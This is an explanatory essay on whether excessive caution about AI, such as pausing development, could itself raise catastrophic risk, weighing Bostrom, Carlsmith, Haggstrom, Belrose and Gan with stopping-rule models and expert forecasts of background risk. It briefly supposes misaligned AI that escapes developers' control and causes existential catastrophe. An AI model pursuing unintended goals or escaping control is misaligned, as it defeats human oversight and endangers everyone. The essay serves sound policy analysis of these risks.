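# Catastrophic risks created by excessive caution about AI

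## What overcaution means and why it is said to be the safer error

The companies and governments that lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how fast to go before anyone knows how dangerous the later stages will be. The main worry is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Such a system might be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Nobody yet knows how hard misalignment is to prevent. If it is easy, a developer that holds back for ten years gives up ten years of medical and economic benefits for very little added safety. If it is hard, a developer that presses on may cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Even a careful developer can therefore turn out to have been too cautious or not cautious enough.

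Restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing or limiting the development or release of more capable AI. Overcaution is more restraint than the evidence available at the time justified, judged by its expected results, and undercaution is less. Later discoveries don't change either judgment. Suppose a company's tests suggest a one-in-five chance that its next model would escape control, and its engineers expect a year's work to halve that chance. The company waits the year, and researchers later establish that the model was harmless all along. Although the delay proved unnecessary, the company was not overcautious, because waiting had the better expected results given what it knew. A rival that released a similar model at the same odds was undercautious, even if no harm followed.

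Overcaution is therefore a mistake by definition, but how large a mistake it can be is an open question. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, describes what it might look like as a standing policy. In a 2026 essay that mostly supports restraint, he observes that some advocates talk as though a pause would be worth having even if the risk of misalignment were 1% or less, regardless of how fast safety research is progressing. Some would lift it only on formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement. He thinks such absolute standards can mislead, because waiting has dangers of its own.

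### The case for erring on the side of caution

Many people who worry about superintelligence believe the asymmetry claim, which is that undercaution can be irrecoverable while overcaution only causes delay. Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, and that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if developers slow down enough to do it. If people accept that such scenarios are realistic but still reject restraint, he sums up their position in those scenarios as "our plan is to die". AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues more mildly that the first-pass answer to whether to try slowing some AI research should be a strong "probably".

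The most ambitious argument for putting safety before speed predates today's AI industry. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) starts from a consideration that seems to favour haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits more than ten trillion potential lives. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

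Bostrom instead concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence lasts years or decades, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas never reaching them wastes all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

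A short calculation recovers the figure. Let L be the number of years for which a civilisation could use these resources, p its chance of ever reaching that stage, and g the amount by which a delay of d years raises that chance. If value accrues evenly over time, the delay is worthwhile when

(p + g)(L − d) > pL, or equivalently d < gL / (p + g).

If L is one billion years, g is 0.01 and success is almost certain, the right-hand side is about ten million years. A longer L or a lower chance of success makes it larger.

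All this assumes an impersonal view, on which the lives of people who do not yet exist count in full. Bostrom says in the same paper that the conclusion weakens for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each current life, which is terrible but comparable with poverty and disease. They might also want advanced technology sooner, since they can benefit from it only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this second perspective and likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that long delays usually do people now alive more harm than good. In a note above the online version, he writes that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside for later work that "might never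 get done".

The omission angered some of his readers. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that many living people care about future generations, so a calculation of their interests that leaves those generations out misdescribes what they want. He also complains that Bostrom never asks for consent, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. These are good objections to using the 2026 paper to justify hurrying, but they do not help to decide whether a delay could itself raise the chance of extinction, which matters on either moral view.

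### The premise that waiting is safe

*Astronomical Waste* treats a delay only as lost time. Its practical maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", supports delay only if waiting lowers the total chance of failure. If waiting raises that chance by even a fraction of a percentage point, the same arithmetic counts just as heavily against delay. The asymmetry claim therefore requires that the delay itself be safe, or at least far safer than the launch it postpones, and the 2003 paper never defends that premise.

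Transition risk is the one-off probability that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Background risk is the yearly probability of catastrophe from everything else, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. For existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, Carlsmith uses an illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year. That is about 10% over a century, which he rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%. If safe superintelligence would end this risk, a one-percentage-point cut in transition risk would justify waiting roughly ten years, whereas *Astronomical Waste* allowed ten million. The 0.1% is a guess, but even a rate a hundred times lower would justify waiting only about a thousand years.

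This undermines the idea that the harms of delay are too small to need measuring, but it doesn't count against short pauses. Carlsmith expects the early years of a delay to add more safety than they take away, and ten years is longer than most developers have proposed to wait.

Waiting might also change the future that people are waiting for. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, identifies four assumptions behind Bostrom's conclusion:

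- value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses;
- people alive today are replaceable without serious moral loss;
- delay does not alter how good the eventual civilisation will be;
- benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits now.

Bostrom had already partly answered two of these criticisms by arguing that his conclusion holds under some diminishing returns and some discounting of the future. The assumption about delay is more open to criticism, because if human values are fragile enough for a slightly misdesigned AI to ruin them, a million years of waiting may damage them too.

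Overcaution causes "only delay" as long as somebody eventually lifts the restraint. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk covers anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so permanently renouncing superintelligence could belong in the same class as extinction. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that losing superintelligence's main benefits forever could be catastrophic.

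### Four senses of "different in kind"

People who call undercaution the worse error may be making any of several comparisons. One is between the worst possible outcomes of each error, and it depends on whether too much restraint could lead to anything as bad as extinction. The usual candidate is a permanent world dictatorship.

Unlike extinction, a needless pause is reversible, because a government can lift it the next year. But a pause may have effects that outlast it. For example, a developer or country could lose its lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of the next one, and lifting the pause would not restore that lead.

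The errors may also differ in how directly they cause harm. A reckless developer does the damage with its own system, while an overcautious one contributes to a disaster only in combination with something else, perhaps a rival's AI, a pathogen or a police force. Directness matters for blame, and it matters somewhat for prediction because each extra step might not happen.

Likelihood is the simplest of the four comparisons. Someone might accept that overcaution can end as badly and as irreversibly as undercaution and still believe that it is a hundred times less likely to. That would be a difference of degree, but it could be large enough to settle what a developer should do.

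Few findings about overcaution bear on all four of these senses, so readers have to judge the evidence against each one separately. A moratorium that governments never lifted is evidence about recoverability, but it is little evidence of how often moratoria stay in place. A survey of forecasters may give a probability for a disaster without showing whether restraint would contribute to it.

### How a pause can backfire

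The fullest catalogue of routes from restraint to harm is in Bostrom's 2026 paper, which lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects beyond postponing the benefits of AI. He does not rank or sort them. Seven could plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe:

- AI work moves underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.
- An exemption for national security shifts the work from civilian to military hands, with less openness, a greater danger of AI-assisted coups and perhaps less competent safety research.
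- States agree to pause, and then some cheat in secret programmes or accusations of cheating lead to conflict.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced, including those from AI that already exists.
- The apparatus that enforces the pause pushes the world towards totalitarian rule.
- An overhang develops: hardware, algorithms or money build up unused, and developers can apply them all at once when the pause ends. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which may be gradual or abrupt, then becomes more abrupt.
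- A moratorium that began as a brief measure hardens into a permanent ban, in law or in practice.

The other seven are costly, but they lead to existential catastrophe only if something further goes wrong:

- The pause comes too early, people conclude that it was pointless, and they refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork and hold up useful applications while leaving the real risks untouched.
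- Nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no disaster follows, and those who gave the warning lose credibility.
- The campaign advertises the strategic value of AI and sharpens competition between states.
- The pause brings recession and pessimism, and people fight harder over what they take to be a fixed stock of wealth.
- Agitation drives some people to extremism or violence and polarises opinion until institutions can no longer pass measured safety rules.
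- Supporters of AI push back, leading firms and officials close ranks, and safety researchers lose money and influence.

Bostrom calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so his list is evidence of what could happen, with hardly any indication of how likely it is. He also mentions effects in the other direction, such as extra funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause. Four of the less drastic items (the unheeded warnings, the sharper competition, the extremism and the pushback) are effects of campaigning rather than of overcaution, since they can occur without any restraint. They are reasons for advocates to choose their words and timing carefully.

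A similar caveat applies to the more serious items. A pause could create an overhang or drive some work abroad and still be justified, if the expected reduction in transition risk outweighed those harms.

### Who holds back

Most of these routes depend on how many developers stop. In unilateral restraint, one company or state holds back while its rivals continue. Collective restraint binds all or most of the leading developers, by law, agreement or force. A national moratorium is a mixture, since it binds all of a country's own companies while their foreign competitors continue.

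A developer that acts alone can use its lead for extra safety work, or it can drop out of the race. Bostrom finds the first option relatively attractive. It requires no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it gains little time, because he estimates current leads at a few months and thinks it is unclear who is ahead. The typical danger of unilateral restraint is that a worse developer takes the lead. Such restraint should do little to prolong background risk, since a rival will probably launch superintelligence anyway.

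Under worldwide collective restraint, no rival overtakes as long as the agreement holds, but background risk accumulates while everyone waits. Somebody also has to enforce the agreement, and Bostrom points out that tight enforcement makes a permanent ban and global totalitarianism more likely, while loose enforcement leaves AI development to covert programmes and the least cooperative states. A critic therefore cannot attribute all fourteen harms in full to any single policy, because measures that guard against some of them make others worse.

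Supporters of a pause face a matching difficulty if they argue for a collective pause but get a unilateral one. In the discussion below *AI pause will likely backfire*, the essay's author calls a global pause highly unlikely and asks what happens if a stopgap adopted by some countries never becomes global, in which case it might be worse than no pause.

In that case, as in several others on Bostrom's list, the final step is that someone less cautious launches a dangerous system. Defenders of the asymmetry claim can therefore answer that every catastrophe blamed on overcaution is really the result of someone else's undercaution (the "reduction claim").

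## Models of how long to wait while other dangers continue

The reduction claim is hardest to defend when the catastrophe has nothing to do with AI. Suppose every country observes a pause, and in its thirtieth year an engineered pandemic that a safe superintelligence could have stopped kills everyone. No developer was incautious, yet the length of the pause contributed to the disaster. Whether the pause was a mistake depends on how much transition risk fell and how much background risk built up over those thirty years. Several simple models compare the two.

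### When waiting stops paying

Let h be the background risk per year and p(t) the transition risk if the launch comes after t years. To get through, humanity must survive the wait and then the launch. If h is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is exp(−ht), so the chance of getting through is

S(t) = exp(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Differentiating the logarithm of S(t) shows that a little more waiting raises it as long as

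−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > h.

Here −p′(t) is how fast transition risk is falling. Dividing it by 1 − p(t), the chance of a safe launch, gives the proportional rate at which that chance is growing. Waiting is worthwhile as long as this rate is higher than the annual background risk.

Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with the same result, that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, h. "Safety" here means the chance of success. If a 10% transition risk falls by a tenth in a year, the chance of success rises from 90% to 91%, an improvement of about 1.1%, and waiting is worthwhile only if that 1.1% exceeds h. Anyone who compared the full 10% with h would wait far too long, and would never launch if research kept removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

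*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* suggests that delay tends to lower total existential risk when AI risk is high relative to all other risks combined, and to raise it when AI risk is relatively low. This rule of thumb works if research removes a steady fraction of the remaining AI risk each year, because a large risk then falls by more percentage points. But a high risk from the transition to advanced AI is not in itself a reason to wait. If that risk were 40% and research could not lower it, each year of waiting would only add risk from other dangers.

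By this reckoning, if the background risk h never drops below some positive level, the chance of surviving without superintelligence goes to zero in the long run, so even a launch with a 90% transition risk would be better than never launching. This conclusion assumes a very long time horizon, and it fails if people find other ways to bring background risk down towards zero.

The derivation also assumes that a safe superintelligence ends background risk. If it only lowered the yearly risk from h to k, the quantity to maximise would be the chance of surviving to some distant date, and h − k would replace h in the inequality. The smaller the reduction, the longer the optimal wait. Carlsmith thinks superintelligence can eventually make civilisation much more secure, but he would not be surprised if the first years after a successful launch were still dangerous. He also notes that superintelligence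 could bring new threats.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Transition risk starts at 10% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, so p(t) = 0.1 × exp(−0.1t). The best time to launch is when p falls to h / (h + 0.1). The table shows the chance of surviving for several waiting times, and includes a third case in which transition risk starts at 50%.

| Wait | Risk starts at 10%, h = 0.1% | Risk starts at 10%, h = 1% | Risk starts at 50%, h = 0.1% |
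|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 year | 90.9% | 90.0% | 54.7% |
| 10 years | 95.4% | 87.2% | 80.8% |
| 23 years | 96.7% | 78.7% | 92.8% |
| 50 years | 95.1% | 60.6% | 94.8% |
| 100 years | 90.5% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 23 years. Waiting a century loses nearly everything that caution gained. By year 23 the transition risk is already below 1%, so waiting another 77 years can reduce it by less than one percentage point, while adding about seven points of background risk. The exact date matters little, though, because any wait between 10 and 50 years comes within two points of the best result.

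With a background risk of 1%, the best wait is about one year, which barely improves on launching immediately. In this example, waiting too long does more harm than launching too soon. People who assumed a risk of 0.1% and waited 23 years would lower their chance of survival by 11 percentage points if the true risk were 1%. If they instead assumed 1% and launched after one year, but the true risk were 0.1%, they would lower it by about six points.

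That reverses when the launch is more dangerous to begin with. In the last column, the best wait is about 39 years, which gives a 95.2% chance of survival. Waiting a century instead lowers that chance by less than five percentage points, while launching immediately lowers it by 45. As a claim about probabilities, the asymmetry claim holds up well for someone who thinks transition risk is high and background risk is low. It is false for someone who thinks transition risk is around 10% and background risk is around 1% a year.

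### The break-even rate for civilisation

Carlsmith makes the same comparison with rough real-world figures. At his illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year, a civilisation that cares mainly about reaching a good long-term future should keep waiting as long as transition risk falls by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. For individuals, he uses a death rate of 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million annual deaths among 8 billion people. He concludes that a fall of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year would justify further delay. He thinks this seems quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

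He leaves out the division by 1 − p, which makes his test slightly too strict. At a transition risk of 50%, a fall of 0.05 percentage points a year would offset a background risk of 0.1%. In the constructed example, transition risk falls by about one point in the first year, roughly ten times his threshold for civilisation. The yearly fall shrinks to that threshold after 23 years.

He cites no measurement of how quickly research reduces the danger, so "easy to achieve" is a judgement. But the case for a few years of delay doesn't require a precise estimate. If transition risk were 20%, researchers would fail his test for civilisation only if they removed less than one two-hundredth of that risk in a year.

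The case for waiting is more sensitive to changes in h, and the available figures for h come from expert forecasts. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a multi-year delay is that the world may become much more dangerous in the meantime, for example because existing AI systems help more people make biological weapons before defences catch up. He adds that AI tools short of superintelligence might instead reduce background risk, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

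A government may also face more background risk than humanity does. If it fears a war that would destroy it but leave most of the world alive, its h might be 1% a year while humanity's is 0.1%. With the numbers from the constructed example, such a government would launch after one year, when the transition risk is about 9%. Humanity as a whole would do better to wait 23 years, when the risk would be 1%.

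### When the background risk is ordinary death

For someone alive today, by far the largest danger during a delay is dying of age or illness, and Bostrom builds his 2026 paper around it. His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

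(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% threshold is so high mainly because it assumes superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the extension were only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching with never launching, which is the comparison least favourable to caution, since most people who want a pause expect it to end. In the online discussion of the paper, its author told a critic that he was not calling a 97% risk acceptable, only saying that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level under the stated assumptions.

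His timing model drops the all-or-nothing choice. People die at a constant rate m0 of 2.5% a year before the launch, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and at a rate m1 of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Expected remaining life is the time lived before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of living to see it and the chance that it goes well. If safety work lowers transition risk at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

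(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

Anyone who already faces a lower risk than that should launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Transition risk at the outset | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
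| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the 50% row, the longest waits come at intermediate rates of safety progress, a pattern Bostrom emphasises. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast. When progress is negligible, the highest risk at which launching at once is still best approaches the 97% found in the simpler calculation.

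The best delays for existing people are much shorter than those for civilisation. If transition risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, existing people do best by launching immediately, while a civilisation with a background risk of 0.1% a year does best by waiting more than twenty years. Almost all of the difference comes from the background rate, which is 25 times higher for individuals.

Even for individuals, a constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of a short delay. At that rate, about 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years. At the 0.75% rate that Carlsmith takes from current deaths, about 7% would, or somewhat more as today's population ages. Bostrom's assumption gets the average remaining lifespan right only because it moves deaths from later decades into the next few years. If his formula uses 0.75% instead, and safety progress is 10% a year, an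 immediate launch is best only when the risk is below 6%, rather than 19%. For a starting risk of 50%, the best wait rises from about nine years to about twenty, or a little less after allowing for ageing.

Bostrom also finds that discounting future years by 3% annually lengthens the waits, because distant centuries count for less while the danger of dying soon still matters almost as much. Assuming a better quality of life after the launch shortens them. Moderate risk aversion lengthens them, since a person's thousandth extra year then matters less than the tenth. Only very high initial risk combined with middling safety progress produces very long delays.

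### Objections to counting only people now alive

Haggstrom's complaints about future generations and consent apply directly to these tables. He also objects that Bostrom measures people's interests mostly by the length and quality of their own lives. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% probability of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks most people would find the question absurd. A defender of the model could answer that people are confused about their own interests, but Haggstrom considers that answer paternalistic, and unappealingly so when the chance of a longer life comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies.

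Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, because the old want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren and the young want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. As Haggstrom points out, this covers only people who are already alive. It leaves out future generations, such as people living in 2200, who would not share today's grandparents' interest in an early launch.

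Even modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. If the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the delay that maximises life expectancy in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years, with a 19% risk at launch and an expectancy of about 910 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that expectancy for later generations could wait nearly 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

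Other readers raised similar objections in the online discussion, and Bostrom answered several of them. He thinks the interests of existing people may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out the implications of each component separately. He does not claim that those interests are the correct standard, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks a preference that the world should not end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he set aside. On consent, he replied that calculating the odds can be useful whoever ought to decide about AI, just as it can help a surgical patient who makes the final decision. When one reader predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration despite its caveats, Bostrom called that plausible.

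The reply about consent is fair but incomplete. Calculating people's interests is different from claiming who may act on the result, but the model also suggests that consent would be hard to get. In Bostrom's account, people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, so no single date is best for everyone. The reply about preferences is less satisfying, because postponing that analysis does not address Haggstrom's complaint about future generations.

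### Safety work on the finished system

So far transition risk has fallen at a steady rate. Bostrom expects the rate to jump once a system capable of superintelligence exists and its developers hold it back from full deployment, because researchers can then examine the system itself, run it under restrictions and use its abilities in their own work. He divides the period after that point into four phases:

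- a few weeks or months of very rapid progress;
- about a year of fast progress, after the easiest problems are solved;
- several years at roughly the pace that prevailed before the system existed;
- an indefinite period of very slow, fundamental research.

With this schedule, the best pause often lasts months or a few years after the system is ready. In many of his scenarios, reaching that point sooner is also better, because more people live to benefit from the fast phases. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An uneven schedule also complicates the stopping rule. During a slow spell before the system exists, −p′/(1 − p) might drop below h, and a developer who launched something then would miss the rapid gains that come later. The developer therefore has to apply the rule to the whole expected course of safety progress, not just the latest year.

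Bostrom's phases are assumptions about how research will go, which he supports with reasons but no measurements. The advice to hurry early depends heavily on these assumptions. It also depends on developers stopping at the end, when the system is most valuable and rivals may be close.

He extends the model to let developers learn about the danger as they reduce it. They run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe at that point. Under the best policy, they launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. A pause of fixed length can't adjust to the results, so it will be too long in some of the cases where the system was safe all along and too short in some of the others.

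The best pause is shorter if the world is more dangerous before advanced AI is launched. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time advanced AI appears, they are more likely to rise than fall, since new weapons spread faster than new medicines get through clinical trials. Even so, doubling the death rate to 5% a year shortens the pauses in his phased model only modestly. An unexpected advance against ageing would lengthen the best pause. If the death rate from ageing were going to fall by 90% within five years, people could wait fifty years with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten.

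A rise in existential risk matters much more for civilisation than for individuals. If that risk rose from 0.1% to 1% a year, an individual's yearly chance of dying in Bostrom's model would rise from 2.5% to about 3.4%. In the constructed example for civilisation, the same increase shortens the best wait from 23 years to one.

Writers disagree somewhat about when to pause. Bostrom wants a pause to come as late as possible, when safety work is most productive. Carlsmith observes that if dangerous capabilities spread during a pause, that is a reason to pause earlier, before AI has increased the background risk.

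Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a later pause is better. His model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Its main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example puts that period at 18 months and the probability of catastrophe at 75% if nobody slows down. The danger during a pause comes from the AI already in use. Pausing for a month is worthwhile when the safety knowledge it adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger during that month.

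If safety research is equally productive throughout, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, because the early systems are not very dangerous to live with and nearly all of the risk is still to come. Later systems are more dangerous to live with and less of the risk is still to come, so at the usual share of computing power for safety research, a pause that starts after about month 16 increases the total risk.

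In Gan's model, pausing at the start is still best even if research productivity triples over the period as systems get stronger. If half of early knowledge also becomes useless for the later systems, the best start moves to month nine, which gives a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. On these numbers, pausing a few months too early does far less harm than not pausing. But the large benefit of any pause comes partly from Gan's assumptions. He calibrated research productivity to the group's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and he treated that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause.

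### Whether a pause slows safety research

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that a pause would slow alignment research, the work of preventing misalignment, because researchers learn a great deal from trying their methods on new and more capable systems. If so, p in the stopping rule would fall more slowly while development is paused.

In the constructed example, with a transition risk of 10% and an annual background risk of 0.1%, waiting at first improves the chance of getting through as long as research removes at least 0.9% of the remaining transition risk each year. A pause could therefore slow research progress from 10% to 1% a year and still be slightly better than an immediate launch, though it would be much less valuable than a pause that didn't slow research. If progress fell from 10% to 2% a year, the best wait would lengthen to 37 years and the chance of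 getting through would drop from 96.7% to 91.8%. With an annual background risk of 1%, research would have to remove 9% of the remaining transition risk each year, so even a small slowdown would make an immediate launch better than waiting.

The usual alternative to a pause is further development, during which researchers keep learning, rather than an immediate launch. Gan's model fits that comparison better, because development resumes after the pause and goes through the same stages as before. Anything learned during the pause therefore adds to what researchers would have learned anyway, provided that it still applies to later systems. When half of early knowledge becomes useless, a pause at the start still cuts the probability of catastrophe in the model by about 44 percentage points, compared with 60 when all of it carries over. The pause would be harmful in this model only if research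 nearly stopped or its results were almost worthless later.

Belrose's point is stronger if developers can pause only once. Pausing for a year before the strongest systems exist might use up a country's lead or the public's patience, leaving no time for safety work once those systems are ready, when that work is most productive.

Much also depends on what a pause forbids. Carlsmith thinks the key purpose of the time gained is alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AIs. He would prefer repeated checks to one long stop followed by an unrestricted race. Developers could move to the next level of capability once they met its safety standard. He admits that a rule permitting some AI research is harder to enforce than one forbidding all of it. Some people who are very pessimistic about current methods would forbid such research anyway, and use the time to enhance human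 intelligence or give up advanced AI altogether. Belrose's objection applies fully to their proposals.

Gan uses illustrative numbers to compare the same options. If developers stop capability research and use all their computing power to serve customers, safety knowledge in his scenario grows at half its usual speed. If they instead move the computing power from capability research to safety research, it grows at 2.16 times its usual speed. Returns diminish quickly, and assigning every chip to safety would raise this to only 2.74 times. A 12-month pause could therefore slow safety research or greatly speed it up, depending on how developers use their computing power.

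Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the probability of catastrophe, and Gan treats this as the central unknown for any regulator. He considers a regulator that promises to cap the danger at about 1.6% per company per month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. In his scenario, no policy can keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as he assumed. The regulator must then either accept more danger from AI or delay a stage for more than a year. A longer delay means more years of background risk, and each of those years adds less safety when research is less productive.

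## Expert forecasts of catastrophe from causes other than AI

Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1% a year goes back to a single book, the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord judged the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 to be one in six and attributed more than half of it to AI. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3%, from nuclear war at 0.1% and from natural pandemics at 0.01%. Researchers have also asked groups of people similar questions, and the answers differ enough to change the best length of a pause by decades.

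### Estimates of extinction

The broadest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in short-range forecasting contests). They gave probabilities, debated them in teams and revised their answers. The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive.

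*What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that the median nuclear expert saw a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, and the median superforecaster a 0.074% chance. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the organisers asked about pandemic extinction in separate surveys rather than in the team debates, because they feared spreading dangerous ideas. In those surveys, biorisk experts put the chance at 1.01% and superforecasters at 0.012%, a much wider gap than for nuclear weapons.

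A total probability P over n years corresponds to a constant yearly rate of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The table uses this formula to convert the tournament's forecasts and Ord's. Rose Hadshar compares Ord's figures with the superforecasters' in an analysis written with the Institute.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe | Tournament experts, extinction | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
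| Pandemics, natural and engineered | 0.034% a year | 0.013% a year | 0.00015% a year |
| Nuclear war | 0.001% a year | 0.007% a year | 0.001% a year |

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree on nuclear war, although his definition is broader and includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. His rate for pandemics is more than 200 times theirs. Older estimates in Williams's comparison are just as far apart. Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008 put extinction from pandemics at 2.05% by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. Pamlin and Armstrong in 2015 gave 0.01% by 2115, or about 0.0001% a year, for an outcome they called "infinite impact".

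All the tournament's figures imply a background risk well below Carlsmith's. The experts' medians for pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 0.02% a year. The superforecasters' medians, with a tiny allowance for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, add up to about 0.001% a year. That may understate what they believed, because they put extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100 and extinction from AI at 0.38%. The remaining 0.6% works out to about 0.008% a year. In the constructed example, rates this low would lengthen civilisation's best wait from 23 years to between 48 and 67. The tournament's figures leave out permanent collapse and dictatorship because it didn't ask about them.

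### Catastrophes that most people would survive

Forecasters in the tournament thought a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, was much more likely than extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate for a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons by 2100 was 4%, 54 times their estimate for extinction. The experts' median was 8%, about 15 times their own extinction estimate. Much of the disagreement about the risk of extinction came from uncertainty about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that might follow a large nuclear war.

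Nuclear war has the longest record of surveys. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) compiled the earlier surveys and conducted the largest so far. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. To qualify as an expert, a participant needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. Few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

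| Year | Event | Who answered | Median | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 50 security experts | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.11% |
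| 2022 | The same | 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over ten million by 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| 2024 | The same | 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | The same | Sample of the US public | 10% | 0.5% |

The estimates vary partly because the questions covered different events, and a single bomb would have satisfied the 2005 question. But the two superforecaster rows are hard to reconcile. They give the same yearly rate for a war that kills at least ten million people as for one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million. Any war that met the higher threshold would also meet the lower one, so the lower one must be at least as likely to be met, and probably much more likely. The two groups answered two years apart and may have had different members, but the matching rates still suggest that people pick a number that feels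 suitably small and adjust it too little for the size of the disaster.

Estimates for pandemics fall more steeply with severity. In a 2025 survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. For pathogens that killed more than 1% of the world's population within five years, the tournament's teams most often used a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, though most thought medicine and public health had since lowered that rate. The superforecasters' median estimates for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity total about 0.02% a year, split almost evenly between natural and engineered pathogens. The biorisk experts gave a similar figure for natural pathogens.

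Using one of these higher rates as civilisation's background risk would make long pauses look far more dangerous than the forecasters believe they are. Survivable disasters still matter when assessing a pause, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity could end safety research for a generation or destroy the agreement that kept developers from racing.

### How much the forecasts can establish

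Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, and even forecasts whose dates have passed are hard to judge by their outcomes. If the 2005 experts were right about a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, there was still an 80% chance of no attack, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against their forecast.

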